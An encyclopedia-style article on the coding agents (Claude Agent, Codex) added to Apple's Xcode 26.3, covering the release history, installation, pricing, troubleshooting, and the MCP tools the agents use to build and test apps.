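# Claude Agent and OpenAI Codex in Apple's Xcode 26.3

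## Xcode before and after version 26.3

Xcode is Apple's free integrated development environment (IDE), a single program in which developers write, debug, build, test and submit apps for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch, Apple TV and Vision Pro. In February 2026 Apple released version 26.3, the first in which AI agents could work inside Xcode. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and Anthropic's Claude Agent or OpenAI's Codex edits the project's files, builds the app, runs its tests and tries to fix whatever fails.

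In 2024, Apple promised an AI assistant for Xcode that it never released. In 2025, it shipped a different one that could write code but not build or test it. Version 26.3 added both abilities in the middle of Apple's yearly cycle, which surprised people who follow the company.

### What building and testing an app involve

An Xcode project is a folder of source files, mostly written in Apple's programming language Swift or the older Objective-C, together with images, translated text and settings. The settings include which devices the app supports and the oldest system version it runs on.

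To turn this folder into an app, the developer builds it. Xcode runs a compiler, which translates the source files into instructions for the processor and checks for errors, such as an undefined name or a date passed to a function that takes a number. If it finds one, the build stops with an error message that gives the file and line. Otherwise, Xcode links the result to Apple's frameworks (ready-made code for buttons, maps, notifications and so on), packages it and signs it with the developer's certificate. Apple distributes the frameworks for each system version in a software development kit (SDK), and new versions of Xcode bring new SDKs.

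A successful build shows only that the code is consistent, so developers write tests to check that the app does what they intended. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of the app and compares the result with the right answer. For example, it might check that a basket holding two items at $5 each comes to $10. A user interface test simulates taps and typing in the running app, on a real device or in a simulator, which imitates an iPhone or another device on the Mac's screen. Developers also look at the app themselves. For a quick look, Xcode can draw a preview, a picture of one screen made from the code without running the whole app.

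App developers spend much of their day changing code, building the app, reading and correcting errors, running tests, looking at the screen and changing the code again.

### Chat models and agents

A developer of a recipe app might want a button that marks a recipe as a favorite. With a chat model, the developer types the request, and the model receives it along with some of the project's code. The model returns new code and perhaps an explanation. If the new code uses a function that does not exist, the developer has to build the app, find the error, and send it back to the model to request a fix.

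A coding agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. The software around the model, called a harness, gives the model tools for reading and changing files, building the project and running tests. The model responds to the developer's request by choosing a tool. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. In the recipe app, the agent might search the project for the screen that shows a recipe, add the button, start a build, receive the message about the missing function, look up the right one in Apple's documentation, correct the line and build again. It stops when it has no more steps to take or needs an answer from the developer.

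Moren's *Apple announces Xcode 26.3 with agentic AI integration* describes tools that keep testing, verifying and fixing errors until the project builds. A successful build is a good stopping point for an agent because the compiler clearly reports success or failure. But a project that builds can still behave incorrectly. The favorite button can compile and still save the wrong recipe, and an agent will notice only if a test or screenshot reveals the mistake.

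### The Model Context Protocol

An agent that works with Xcode needs a way to tell Xcode to build a project and to get the errors back. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such connections between agents and programs. Without a shared standard, ten agents and ten programs would need a hundred separate connections. A program that supports MCP can offer a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. An agent that supports MCP can fetch the list, call a tool and read the result, regardless of who made the program.

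Anthropic introduced MCP in the fall of 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following year, according to Engadget's *Apple just made Xcode better for vibe coding*. In Xcode 26.3, the built-in agents use MCP to build projects, run tests and search documentation, the head of the Xcode team says in Apple's *Meet agentic coding in Xcode*. Agents running elsewhere on the Mac can also use MCP to reach these tools, through mcpbridge, a small command-line program that comes with Xcode.

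### Swift Assist, the assistant that never shipped

At its annual Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC) on 10 June 2024, Apple (2024) announced Xcode 16 with two AI features. Predictive code completion runs on the developer's Mac and suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. Swift Assist would use a larger model on Apple's servers to answer questions and write code from plain-language requests. Apple said it would not store developers' code or train models on it, and that Swift Assist would come "later this year."

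Xcode 16 shipped with code completion but without Swift Assist. Michael Tsai's blog post *Whither Swift Assist?* (2025) pointed out the following March that Swift Assist had never even appeared in a beta. Apple had announced neither a delay nor a cancellation. MacRumors' *Apple Announced Swift Assist at WWDC 2024... So Where Is It?* (2025) gathered complaints from developers, one of whom guessed, almost correctly, that Apple might quietly drop the feature in favor of better integration with ChatGPT.

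Swift Assist did exist outside a presentation, though some of those asking had wondered whether it did. John Voorhees of MacStories watched a live demonstration in June 2024. Daring Fireball's *Apple Did Demo Swift Assist at WWDC Last Year* (2025) adds a second account, from an unnamed developer whom Apple invited to try the feature late in 2024. By this account, the interface was complete but the model was weak. It could make a very basic demonstration app from a one-line request but "fell apart on more complex tasks." This is a single anonymous report, relayed by the blog's author, John Gruber, but it fits Apple's later decision to keep the idea of an assistant and give up on supplying the only model for it.

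### The coding assistant of Xcode 26

In 2025 Apple renumbered its software to match the coming year, so Xcode 26 followed Xcode 16. At Apple's conference that June, Craig Federighi, its head of software, said that the company had "expanded" its vision for Swift Assist and would let developers use a language model of their choice, as 9to5Mac's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2025) reported. The journalist Benjamin Mayo, quoted in Tsai (2025), interpreted this, at least half jokingly, as an admission that Apple had failed and started over. Voorhees, who saw both versions, did find that the new one hardly resembled the old. In 2024 Apple had told him that Swift Assist could not change several files at once. MacStories' *Swift Assist, Part Deux* (2025) describes a new version that could, and that also marked its proposed changes in color and let the developer undo them step by step. Apple's press release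 no longer used the name Swift Assist.

The new assistant was a chat window in Xcode's left sidebar. ChatGPT was built in and required no account. Developers could also connect other providers with an API key, a code that gives a program paid access to a company's models, or run a model on their own Mac. A second feature, Coding Tools, added a small menu beside the code for common requests, such as explaining a passage, documenting it or making a preview.

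At first, developers needed an API key to use Claude in the Xcode 26 betas. In late August, in what looked like the last beta, Apple made OpenAI's GPT-5 the default model and let Claude subscribers sign in with their accounts. Verwer (2025), in *Issue 724* of iOS Dev Weekly, tried both models on a few simple tasks. Claude updated the affected tests with every change and added new ones without being asked, while GPT-5 several times required a new conversation after a few messages. Verwer called the comparison anecdotal and suspected that OpenAI's servers were overloaded. Xcode 26 came out in mid-September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind the Claude sign-in. According to Anthropic, Claude gathered context from the project automatically and accepted attached files.

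The assistant could not run anything. Dave Verwer had complained about this as early as June, when the first beta was a few weeks old. His *Issue 716* (Verwer, 2025) called the assistant better than expected but still behind the leading tools, because agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code had arrived in the meantime. Claude Code, which works in the Mac's terminal, could start a build, read the output and correct its own syntax errors. A developer using Xcode's chat window had to run the build and then explain to the model what had gone wrong.

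Xcode 26 added a button beside errors and warnings that passes the problem to the assistant for a fix, a change that Apple's *Xcode updates* (2026) lists under June 2025. The developer still had to start each build and press each button. Anthropic later described this version as limited to "individual, turn-by-turn requests."

The assistant could also damage code when it wasn't working as an agent. In a comment on Tsai's (2025) post about the final release, one reader described asking it a question about AppKit, Apple's older framework for Mac interfaces. The answer was fabricated and ended up in the reader's code. The reader was not sure whether a stray click had accepted the change, but it was easy to undo because all earlier work was already saved in the project's version history.

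Verwer ended the June piece by asking whether Apple, which introduces big features once a year, could keep up with coding agents that were changing every few months. Verwer wrote that Apple could compete if it improved the assistant during the life of Xcode 26, but not if developers had to wait for Xcode 27.

### The release of 26.3

About seven months later, on 3 February 2026, Apple published a release candidate of Xcode 26.3, a likely final version, for all members of its paid developer program. Apple said in *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026) that Claude Agent and Codex could now break down tasks, make decisions based on the project's structure and use Xcode's own tools. Agents could search Apple's documentation, look through the project's files, change its settings, capture previews to check their work visually, and repeatedly build and fix the project. Developers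 who preferred another agent could connect it through MCP. Apple promised general release on the App Store "soon."

Both companies' agents were existing products. Anthropic said that Claude Agent in Xcode runs on the Claude Agent SDK, the same harness that powers Claude Code, which many developers already used in the terminal. Apple connected Claude Agent to Xcode's tools and gave it instructions and documentation for Apple's platforms. Engadget reported, citing Apple, that the company had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to reduce the number of tokens the agents use. Tokens are the units of text by which providers measure and bill the use of a model.

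Apple released iOS 26.3, macOS 26.3 and its other systems on 11 February without Xcode 26.3, as Mendes noted in *Apple rolls out Xcode 26.3 Release Candidate 2*. Oddly, Apple released the first beta of Xcode 26.4 about a week later, before it had finished 26.3. A second release candidate (RC 2) of 26.3 followed on 20 February. The final version, promised "soon", came out on 26 February after a little over three weeks, and AppleInsider covered it in *Xcode with vibecoding AI agents to help build apps is now available*.

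RC 2 changed more than a second release candidate usually does. iClarified's *Apple Seeds Xcode 26.3 RC 2 With Claude 4.6 Support [Download]* (2026) lists support for Anthropic's newly released Claude 4.6 and a newer version of Codex, 0.98.0. Apple also introduced permissions that limit what outside agents can do in Xcode. Several repairs concerned the agents directly:

- Model providers that a developer had added by hand no longer disappeared when Xcode restarted.
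- Starting Codex no longer overwrote the developer's own list of MCP tools.
- The button that asks for a fix to an error no longer crashed Xcode.

Some faults remained. Files that a developer pasted into the conversation did not always reach the agent, and some settings took effect only after a restart.

### Why February?

Several commentators thought the timing was the most interesting thing about the release. Tsai (2026) kept a running record of their reactions in *Xcode 26.3*. John Gruber found it "super-duper interesting" that Apple had felt a need to release the agents in February instead of holding them for WWDC in June. He added that Apple had sent out a press release even before the final version was ready.

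Apple gave no reason for the date, so the explanations are guesses. Jason Anthony Guy presumed that Apple wanted some of the excitement around Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two rival coding tools. The developer Jordan Morgan argued that the material Apple had prepared for the agents was too thorough to have been thrown together in response to OpenAI's new Codex app for the Mac. The two views are compatible, since Apple could have worked on the feature for months and still hurried the announcement. Apple announced an unfinished version, which suggests some hurry but does not show what caused it.

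A second guess, from the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, was that Apple had held back the final release to update Codex. On 19 February he had complained that Xcode's Codex was stuck on an older model, gpt-5.2-codex, and the next day the second release candidate (RC 2) arrived with a version that could use gpt-5.3-codex. The timing fits, but it would also fit an ordinary delay. Xcode Releases, an account that tracks Apple's versions, pointed out that 14.3, 15.3 and 16.3 had also had two release candidates each, and none of those contained agents.

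### Versions since 26.3

Apple has changed the agents in most releases since Xcode 26.3, and many steps that were correct in February 2026 no longer match what developers see on screen.

| Version | Date | Main change for developers who use agents |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4 | First beta in February 2026, final release in the spring | Mostly fixes, including to MCP connections |
| 26.5 | May 2026 | Developers can queue messages; agents can ask clarifying questions |
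| 26.6 | 25 June 2026 | Google's Gemini joins Claude Agent and Codex; other agents can connect through the Agent Client Protocol |
| 27 | Announced 8 June 2026, final release in mid-September | Planning before coding, plug-ins, control of simulated devices |
| 27.1 | October 2026 | None of note; support for the iPhone Duo |
| 27.2 | End of October 2026 | A project file format that agents can edit more easily |
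| 27.3 | First beta 3 November 2026 | GitHub Copilot joins the coding assistant |

The two changes in 26.5 both made it easier to steer an agent during a long task, and they were the only ones MacTech (2026) picked out from Apple's notes. Version 26.6 widened the choice of agents. *Apple adds Google Gemini coding assistant in Xcode 26.6 update* (Hall, 2026) mentions the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) alongside Gemini. ACP is easy to confuse with MCP, which lets an agent use another program's tools, whereas ACP lets an editor such as Xcode host another developer's agent inside its own window.

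The changes in Xcode 27 were larger. Apple (2026) announced that agents would discuss a plan with the developer before writing code and would operate an app in the simulator to check their work. The first beta also moved the coding assistant from the sidebar, where it was in 26.3, to the main editing area, according to Apple's notes as reproduced in Releasebot's *Xcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

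The current version in December 2026 is Xcode 27.2. It requires a Mac with macOS Tahoe 26.6 or later, according to Apple's release notes, which Tsai quoted on 30 October in *Xcode 27.2* (2026). Version 27.3 is still in beta. MacRumors' *Apple Releases Xcode 27.3 Beta With Three New Features* (2026) reported the first beta at the start of November, and the matching versions of iOS and macOS were still in testing on 30 November, according to AppleInsider's *Third developer betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 are out now* (2026).

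Developers who have moved to macOS 27 cannot always go back to Xcode 26.3. Tsai (2026), in *Xcode 27*, quotes Christian Beer, who ran into a build error in the new version and wanted to check the project in Xcode 26, but macOS 27 would not open that version. Owners of Intel Macs must stay on the 26 series because Xcode 27 runs only on Macs with Apple processors.

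## Installing an agent and paying for it

Some Macs can install Xcode 26.3 but cannot run its agents. Xcode itself needs macOS Sequoia 15.6 or later, according to iClarified's *Apple Releases Xcode 26.3 With Autonomous AI Agents, Claude 4.6 Support [Download]* (2026). In *Does Xcode 26.3's official MCP Server require Apple Silicon?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a product manager said the agentic features of 26.3 and later require macOS 26.2 or above. The product manager was replying to a developer with an Intel Mac on macOS 15.7.4, where mcpbridge crashed at launch because the system lacked code it relies on.

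Apple's *What’s new in Xcode* states that coding intelligence requires a Mac with Apple silicon (Apple's own processors), but Xcode 26.3 also offers the agents on Intel Macs. In *Xcode 26.3 Codex Account just spinning*, the owner of an Intel MacBook Pro could download both agents but could not sign in to either. According to a later post on Apple's *Coding intelligence* forum, Xcode downloads only the Apple silicon build of each agent, which cannot start on an Intel processor, and shows no error. The post recommends replacing the downloaded file with the Intel build of the same version and correcting the checksum stored beside it. The next Xcode update may undo this repair.

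Codex no longer works in Xcode 26.3 on any Mac. According to a notice on Apple's forum, *Please upgrade Xcode to continue using Codex*, Codex would be unavailable in that version from 8 May 2026, and developers would need 26.4 or later.

### Adding an agent in the settings

The current steps, from Apple's *Setting up coding intelligence*, are short:

1. Choose Xcode > Settings and select Intelligence in the sidebar.
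2. Under Agents, click Get beside the agent, then click Install.
3. In the agent's settings, click the More button (…) in the Account row and follow the instructions to sign in.
4. Choose the agent in the coding assistant and type a request.

In Xcode 26.3, Codex was listed under an OpenAI entry in the settings, according to *Agentic coding in Xcode*, a post on the blog Swift with Majid. The settings now have separate groups for agents, MCP and chat.

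The chat group is easy to confuse with the agents because it contains products from the same companies. "ChatGPT in Xcode" and "Claude Sonnet & Opus" are chat models of the kind that came with Xcode 26, while Claude Agent and Codex are agents that automatically get Xcode's tools for building and testing. The bug report *Xcode 26.3 RC* shows that, in the release candidate of 26.3, the menu for a new conversation offered both "Claude Agent" and "Claude Sonnet 4.5".

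Each product also has its own sign-in, so signing in to ChatGPT in Xcode does not sign the developer in to Codex. If Codex stops working, the cause may be its account, even if ChatGPT still works.

### Who pays whom

Developers pay Anthropic or OpenAI, not Apple. A footnote to Apple's announcement warned that the two companies' terms of service may apply.

The first news reports differed on how the companies charge. MacRumors' *Xcode 26.3 Lets AI Agents From Anthropic and OpenAI Build Apps Autonomously* said developers would pay for API usage, charged per token. 9to5Mac's *Apple announces agentic coding in Xcode with Claude Agent and Codex integration* reported that developers could sign in with an account or enter an API key.

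The companies' own pages support 9to5Mac's report. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, SDK usage counts toward the subscription's limits when a developer signs in with a Claude plan. Claude Agent in Xcode runs on this SDK, so the same rule should apply there. In September 2025, Anthropic described a similar arrangement for the chat version, with one set of limits across all its products and a portion available through Xcode.

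OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* lists Codex as part of every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. The page does not mention Xcode, but Codex in Xcode uses the same ChatGPT sign-in. One developer in the forum thread *Agents in Xcode* describes using Codex in Xcode with a Plus account.

| Plan | Price per month | Does it cover the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free | $0 | No |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Yes, with five-hour and weekly limits |
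| Claude Max 5x | $100 | Yes, with five times Pro's usage |
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | Yes, for quick tasks |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Yes, for light use |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Yes, 15–80 GPT-5.5 messages per five hours |
| ChatGPT Pro | From $100 | Yes, with five or 20 times the usage of Plus |

The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* as of May 2026 and exclude that month's temporary bonuses. The Claude prices come from MintMCP, a company that sells tools for managing AI agents, and may be out of date.

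Anthropic also sells an Ultra plan above Max, with a weekly limit but normally no five-hour limit. For companies, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Team or Enterprise plan* lists Claude Code as included with every Team seat. In September 2025, only the more expensive premium seats included it.

Claude subscribers who reach a usage limit can wait for it to reset, upgrade, buy usage credits or switch to API billing, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan*. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers can also buy credits. Codex can usually finish its current turn after reaching the limit, while Claude Code gets only a small extra allowance to complete its current step.

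### Changes to the terms in 2026

Anthropic announced changes to how plans cover the Agent SDK, then paused them on 15 June 2026. SDK use still counts toward the ordinary subscription limits.

On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans. The credits pay for use of the Agent SDK with an API key from the linked account. It is unclear whether they also cover use in Xcode. Claude Agent runs on the SDK, which suggests that they should, but Anthropic excludes Claude Code from the credits, and neither page mentions Xcode. The change does not affect developers who sign in with a plan instead of an API key.

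On 2 April, OpenAI began calculating credits by tokens instead of by an average price per message, which makes long tasks visibly more expensive than short ones. On 31 August, it removed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, but developers with an API key can still use both.

### What a task costs with an API key

An API bill covers new input, output and cached input. New input is whatever the model has not yet processed, such as a source file or a list of build errors. Output is what the model writes. Cached input is the part of the conversation that the provider has recently processed and stored. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step of the agent's loop, and the provider charges less for the cached part.

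Suppose an agent adds a feature in 30 steps, using 160,000 tokens of new input, 2.5 million tokens of cached input and 20,000 tokens of output, and that a million tokens cost $5 as new input, $0.50 as cached input and $25 as output. These figures are illustrative, and a developer would need to replace the prices with the current rates for the chosen model.

| Tokens | Amount | Assumed price per million | Cost |
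|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 160,000 | $5.00 | $0.80 |
| Cached input | 2,500,000 | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| Output | 20,000 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | | | $2.55 |

With eight such tasks in a month, the API bill would exceed the $20 price of Claude Pro or ChatGPT Plus. One task on each of 21 working days would cost about $54. These figures depend heavily on caching. If the provider charged the full input price for every token, the same task would cost $13.80.

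Neither company states its plan limits as a fixed number of tokens, so an exact comparison is impossible. But OpenAI's range for Plus starts at 15 messages in five hours. If each task takes one message, even that would allow more than eight tasks in an afternoon, unless a weekly limit intervened. So a plan looks cheaper for anyone who uses an agent regularly. An API key makes more sense for occasional use. It also makes more sense for automated jobs on a shared machine, and OpenAI recommends it for those.

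A developer can also run up API charges by accident. Anthropic warns that if a Mac has a key stored in the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, Claude Code uses that key instead of the subscription. Claude Agent in Xcode uses the same harness and may do the same, so anyone with such a key should check where the charges are going.

### Choosing a model

Claude Agent normally runs Anthropic's models and Codex runs OpenAI's, so users choose an agent before choosing a model. Claude Agent's menu includes Sonnet, Opus, a combination of the two, and "Default".

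The "Default" model setting can use up a plan's allowance quickly. In July 2026 a developer reported on Apple's forum that Claude Agent, while set to "Default", had used Fable, a model not listed in the menu. It used up the entire five-hour allowance of a Max 5x plan in two minutes. The developer traced the problem to an environment variable that overrode the menu. This is one report, but Anthropic gives Fable its own weekly limit on Max and Ultra plans, so it is worth checking which model is running before starting a long task.

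The models available in Codex depend on the agent's version as well as the plan. In *Xcode won't sign into ChatGPT Codex account anymore* (2026), one developer reports having the same release candidate of Xcode 26.5 on two Macs. The first had Codex 0.129.0-alpha.9 and could use GPT-5.5. The second was stuck on Codex 0.120.0, which offered nothing newer than GPT-5.4.

### Keeping the agent up to date

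In Apple's introductory video, the head of the Xcode team says that developers can download the agents with a click and that "they update automatically."

Codex in Xcode 26.3 got GPT-5.3-Codex only with Apple's second release candidate. Troughton-Smith, quoted by Tsai, thought this might show how Apple would handle model updates in general, in which case developers would have to wait for a new Xcode to get a new model.

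Some developers didn't wait. *Agentic coding in Xcode* calls the copies bundled with the final 26.3 a bit outdated and shows how to replace them with a symbolic link, a file that redirects one location to another. With Claude Code already installed on the Mac, this Terminal command makes Xcode 26.3 use that copy:

`ln -sf $(which claude) ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3/claude`

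The command is specific to 26.3. The instructions for repairing agents on Intel Macs, which are more recent, give a different folder.

By spring, Xcode could update an agent separately from the rest of the program, though not reliably. In April, a developer reported on Apple's *Coding intelligence* forum that they had accepted an update of Claude Agent from version 2.1.59 to 2.1.81, but that installing Xcode 26.4.1 brought back the older version, which Xcode then treated as the newest.

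Apple words its current documentation more carefully than the video, saying that Xcode updates downloaded agents automatically "if possible." Developers can see the installed version under Settings > Components > Other Components, where they can also delete an agent and download it again.

Even a current Xcode can contain an old agent. Hall reported Google's Gemini as the third coding assistant in Xcode 26.6. In August, a developer in Hong Kong, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services, complained that the Xcode 27 betas still used an old version of Google's agent. It could not call the newer, cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash, so the developer had to pay for an older model.

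### Local models and other providers

The simplest alternative for developers who cannot or do not want to send code to Anthropic or OpenAI is to add another chat provider in the Intelligence settings. The developer selects Locally Hosted and enters a port number for a model that runs on the same Mac, or selects Internet Hosted and enters the address of a model on the internet.

The provider must support the Chat Completions API, a common format for exchanging messages with a model. Xcode also expects a list of the provider's models at an address ending in `/v1/models`, which not all providers have. In *How can I use private AI agents in Xcode 26.3?*, a developer who tried to add models from the Chinese company Z.ai got the message "Provider is not valid." Another suggested a proxy, a small program that translates requests between Xcode and the provider.

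Claude Agent itself can also run on another company's model. The developer who started the thread did it in five steps:

1. Create a free Claude account and generate an API key.
2. Set up Claude Code to use the private model by editing its `settings.json` file.
3. Enable Claude Agent in Xcode with the API key and leave the model on "Default".
4. Copy the settings file to the folder where Xcode keeps Claude Agent's configuration.
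5. Restart Xcode and ask the agent which model it is.

The last step is a weak check because models sometimes misidentify themselves. The private provider's request log is better evidence.

A product manager in the same thread recommended Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on a Mac. Local models have no charge per token, but reprocessing a conversation, which adds to an API bill, can slow them down. A commenter passed on advice to set `CLAUDE_CODE_ATTRIBUTION_HEADER` to 0 in the settings file, because the default can invalidate the cache and force the Mac to process the whole conversation again.

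Companies have found setup harder. One developer whose employer buys model access through Microsoft's cloud could use the models for chat in Xcode but found no way to connect them to the built-in agents. Another, on a network without internet access, copied Claude Agent's files from a different Mac, but Xcode 26.3 did not recognize them. Since version 26.6, developers can also add other agents through ACP.

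### When the agent will not connect

The message "Your request couldn't be completed" can appear even when the settings show the developer as signed in, and it does not identify the fault. In *Xcode 26.3 RC*, Claude Agent returned it in response to "HI", although the same subscription worked in the terminal. A developer using ChatGPT in Xcode 26.2 got the same message because OpenAI's server had rejected part of the request. That explanation appeared only after the developer clicked the details button, so clicking it is the first thing to try. Running Claude Code or Codex in the terminal with the same account helps show whether the account or Xcode is at fault.

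In Xcode 26.4, Claude Agent often stopped after several hours with error 401 and a message that its sign-in token had expired. (This token is a temporary pass, unrelated to the tokens used for billing.) Restarting Xcode did not help. Developers had to sign out of Claude in the settings and sign in again, in some cases every day.

A different error, "JSON-RPC global stream failed", affected Codex, apparently after the update to 26.4.1. JSON-RPC is a format programs use to send commands to each other, so the error suggests that the connection between Xcode and the Codex program broke. The developer who reported it on Apple's forum had not reached a usage limit and could still use ChatGPT's chat. Nobody had replied with a solution. Deleting Codex under Components and downloading it again has fixed other Codex faults, so it is reasonable to try, but there are no reports of it fixing this one.

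The most persistent failure is a sign-in loop in Codex. The browser shows that the developer has signed in, but Xcode still shows "Not Signed In". Reports began around 8 May 2026, the day Codex stopped working in 26.3, and they cover versions 26.4 to 27.0. In *Agents in Xcode*, two developers found that a ChatGPT Pro account failed where a Plus or free account worked. A third had used Codex on Plus but lost access after upgrading to Pro.

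The remedies have worked for some people and not for others:

- The developer who started that thread could sign in after installing the final release of 26.5.
- Another had success with Xcode 27 beta 5 and Codex 0.145.0, a combination that also added sign-in with a device code.
- Two developers still could not sign in with the finished Xcode 27.0, but a third fixed it by deleting the Codex component and downloading it again.
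- Signing in with a configuration file, an option in 26.5, worked for one developer. For another, Xcode then showed the account as signed in but Codex still failed to authenticate.

An API key is a possible stopgap, with the costs described above. In *Xcode 26.4*, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber who could no longer sign in switched to a key and hit an API limit within about a day.

The agents sometimes do not appear in the settings. Developers reported this in Xcode 26.6 and a beta of Xcode 27, in one case on a recent Mac with an M4 Pro processor. Apple says Claude and ChatGPT can be turned on "where available", so the developer's region may be the cause. On a company's Mac, an administrator may have turned off the coding assistant.

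## What the agent does after a request

Apple's introductory video for Xcode 26.3 follows one request from start to finish. Ken, the head of the Xcode team, opens Landmarks, a sample app about national parks, mountain ranges and other places. Ken asks Claude Agent to get weather data from WeatherKit, Apple's weather service, and to show a seven-day forecast in Liquid Glass, the translucent design that Apple introduced in 2025. In the video, Apple shows the agent taking these steps:

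1. It breaks the request into smaller steps, which appear in the coding assistant.
2. It reads the project's files and structure to find where the changes belong.
3. It searches Apple's documentation for Liquid Glass, because the request mentioned it.
4. It adds an entitlement, a declaration that lets the app use a restricted service such as WeatherKit.
5. It writes a class that fetches the weather, a view for the current conditions and an overlay for the forecast.
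6. It builds the project, and the build fails.
7. It reads the build errors and fixes them.
8. It summarizes the changes.

The agent created three new files with over 400 lines of code. Ken says this took minutes and would have taken hours by hand, and calls the result "a great first draft, ready to review and refine."

Apple produced this demonstration and chose the app, the request and the recording. Landmarks is also an easy case, since Apple publishes its code and the model may well have seen it in training. The video doesn't give the number of build errors, attempts to fix them or tokens used. It is good evidence of the order of an agent's steps, but not of how often agents succeed on a developer's own project.

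### What passes between the model, the harness and Xcode

The harness starts the agent's loop by sending the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. To use a tool, the model responds with a tool call containing the tool's name and inputs. The harness passes the call to Xcode through MCP and adds Xcode's result to the conversation.

The video does not name the tools behind each step, but the tool list of Xcode 26.3 suggests roughly this exchange:

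| Step | What the model asks for | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project | A list of files, then the contents of some of them | File paths, then numbered lines of code |
| Look up Liquid Glass | A documentation search | Matching articles, with code samples |
| Write the new code | A new file, with its path and full text | Confirmation and the number of lines written |
| Build | A build of the project | Success or failure, with a list of errors |
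| Fix an error | A replacement for one piece of text in a file | The number of replacements made |
| Finish | Nothing | Nothing, since the model writes the summary itself |

Adding the entitlement has no exact match in this table, because Xcode 26.3 had no tool for it. Entitlements are stored in a small text file, which the agent probably edited directly.

The summary is also less reliable than the other results, such as build errors, which come from the compiler. The model writes the summary of its own work and can omit a change or describe one wrongly.

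The harness also has its own tools, including one that runs terminal commands, and these overlap with Xcode's. In February 2026 the developer Gui Rambo, quoted by Tsai, spent several hours with the agents in 26.3 and found this overlap the most frustrating part. The agents sometimes ran terminal commands to do things Xcode's tools could do, even reading a file, but they usually used Xcode when told to.

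### The 20 tools of Xcode 26.3

The day after Apple published the first release candidate, a developer asked Xcode for its tool list and posted the response on GitHub as *Xcode 26.3.0 RC 1 MCP tools/list response* (keith, 2026). It contains 20 tools:

| Function | Tools | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Files | `XcodeLS`, `XcodeGlob`, `XcodeGrep`, `XcodeRead`, `XcodeWrite`, `XcodeUpdate`, `XcodeMakeDir`, `XcodeMV`, `XcodeRM` | List, find, search, read, create, edit, move and delete files |
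| Builds | `BuildProject`, `GetBuildLog` | Build the project and look through the log |
| Tests | `GetTestList`, `RunAllTests`, `RunSomeTests` | Find and run tests |
| Diagnostics | `XcodeListNavigatorIssues`, `XcodeRefreshCodeIssuesInFile` | Get current errors and warnings for the project or one file |
| Snippets | `ExecuteSnippet` | Run a few lines of code |
| Previews | `RenderPreview` | Draw one screen and save a picture of it |
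| Documentation | `DocumentationSearch` | Search Apple's developer documentation |
| Windows | `XcodeListWindows` | Find out which projects are open |

All but two of the tools need an identifier for the Xcode window that holds the project. The exceptions are `XcodeListWindows`, which supplies the identifiers, and `DocumentationSearch`, which doesn't depend on a project.

The file tools work on the project as Xcode organizes it, which can differ from the folders on disk. A file can be in the right folder but not in the project, and Xcode then leaves it out of the build. `XcodeWrite` avoids this by adding each new file to the project. `XcodeRead` returns up to 600 lines at a time by default, with line numbers. To edit a file, the agent gives `XcodeUpdate` the old text and the new text, so it doesn't have to rewrite a long file to change one line. `XcodeRM` removes a file from the project and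 moves it to the Trash unless the agent specifies otherwise.

`RunAllTests` returns the number of tests that passed, failed, were skipped or did not run, followed by up to 100 individual results with the failures first. In the first release candidate, each result gave the test's name and state but no reason for a failure. An agent could learn that the basket test had failed without learning that the total came to $15 instead of $10.

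Apple tried to correct this but had some trouble. A bug report on Apple's forum, *Xcode 26.3 MCP xcode-tools*, describes both test-running tools failing consistently because their results lacked a required list of errors for each test. Apple seems to have added the list to the tools' specification before the tools supplied it. *Generated Server Proxy for new Xcode Tools MCP Server in Xcode 26.4* (odrobnik, 2026) contains the tool definitions for the third beta of 26.4, which include error messages for each test and the path of a file with the complete results.

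The agent can use `ExecuteSnippet` to answer questions that are too small for a test. It picks a Swift file and writes a few lines of code, which Xcode builds and runs as if they were part of that file. The snippet can therefore use code that is private to the file. Xcode returns whatever the lines print. In the weather example, an agent could check how a function formats a temperature of minus three degrees.

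Several of these tools have no equivalent outside Xcode, so XcodeBuildMCP, an independent project that lets agents build Apple apps from the command line, planned to connect to Xcode. The project's *Xcode IDE MCP Bridge Plan* lists previews, documentation search, snippets and Xcode's issue list among the things that Apple's command-line build program cannot provide.

### Why build errors come as a list

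When a build fails, `BuildProject` returns a message about the result, the time taken and a list of errors. Each error has a type and a message and, where Xcode can determine them, a file and line number. For the weather feature, an error might look like this:

```json
{
  "classification": "error",
  "filePath": "Landmarks/ForecastView.swift",
  "lineNumber": 42,
  "message": "value of type 'DayWeather' has no member 'maxTemperature'"
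}
```

The agent can read the code around line 42, search the documentation for `DayWeather`, find that the correct name is `highTemperature` and replace it.

The compiler's ordinary output also includes the file, line and message for each error, so an agent can work without this list, as Claude Code does in the terminal. But in a full build log, the errors are mixed in with the complete command for every file and whatever each command printed, and the log can run to thousands of lines.

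Suppose a log has 5,000 lines of 20 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total. At the illustrative prices used earlier, sending it to the model once would cost $0.50. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so 20 further steps would add $1.00 even at the lower cached price. A list of three errors might take 200 tokens and cost about a third of a cent over the same 21 steps. A harness can shorten the log instead, but it may cut the line that contains the error.

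The agent can still read the build log through `GetBuildLog`, which can filter it by severity, file or text and also returns the path to the full log.

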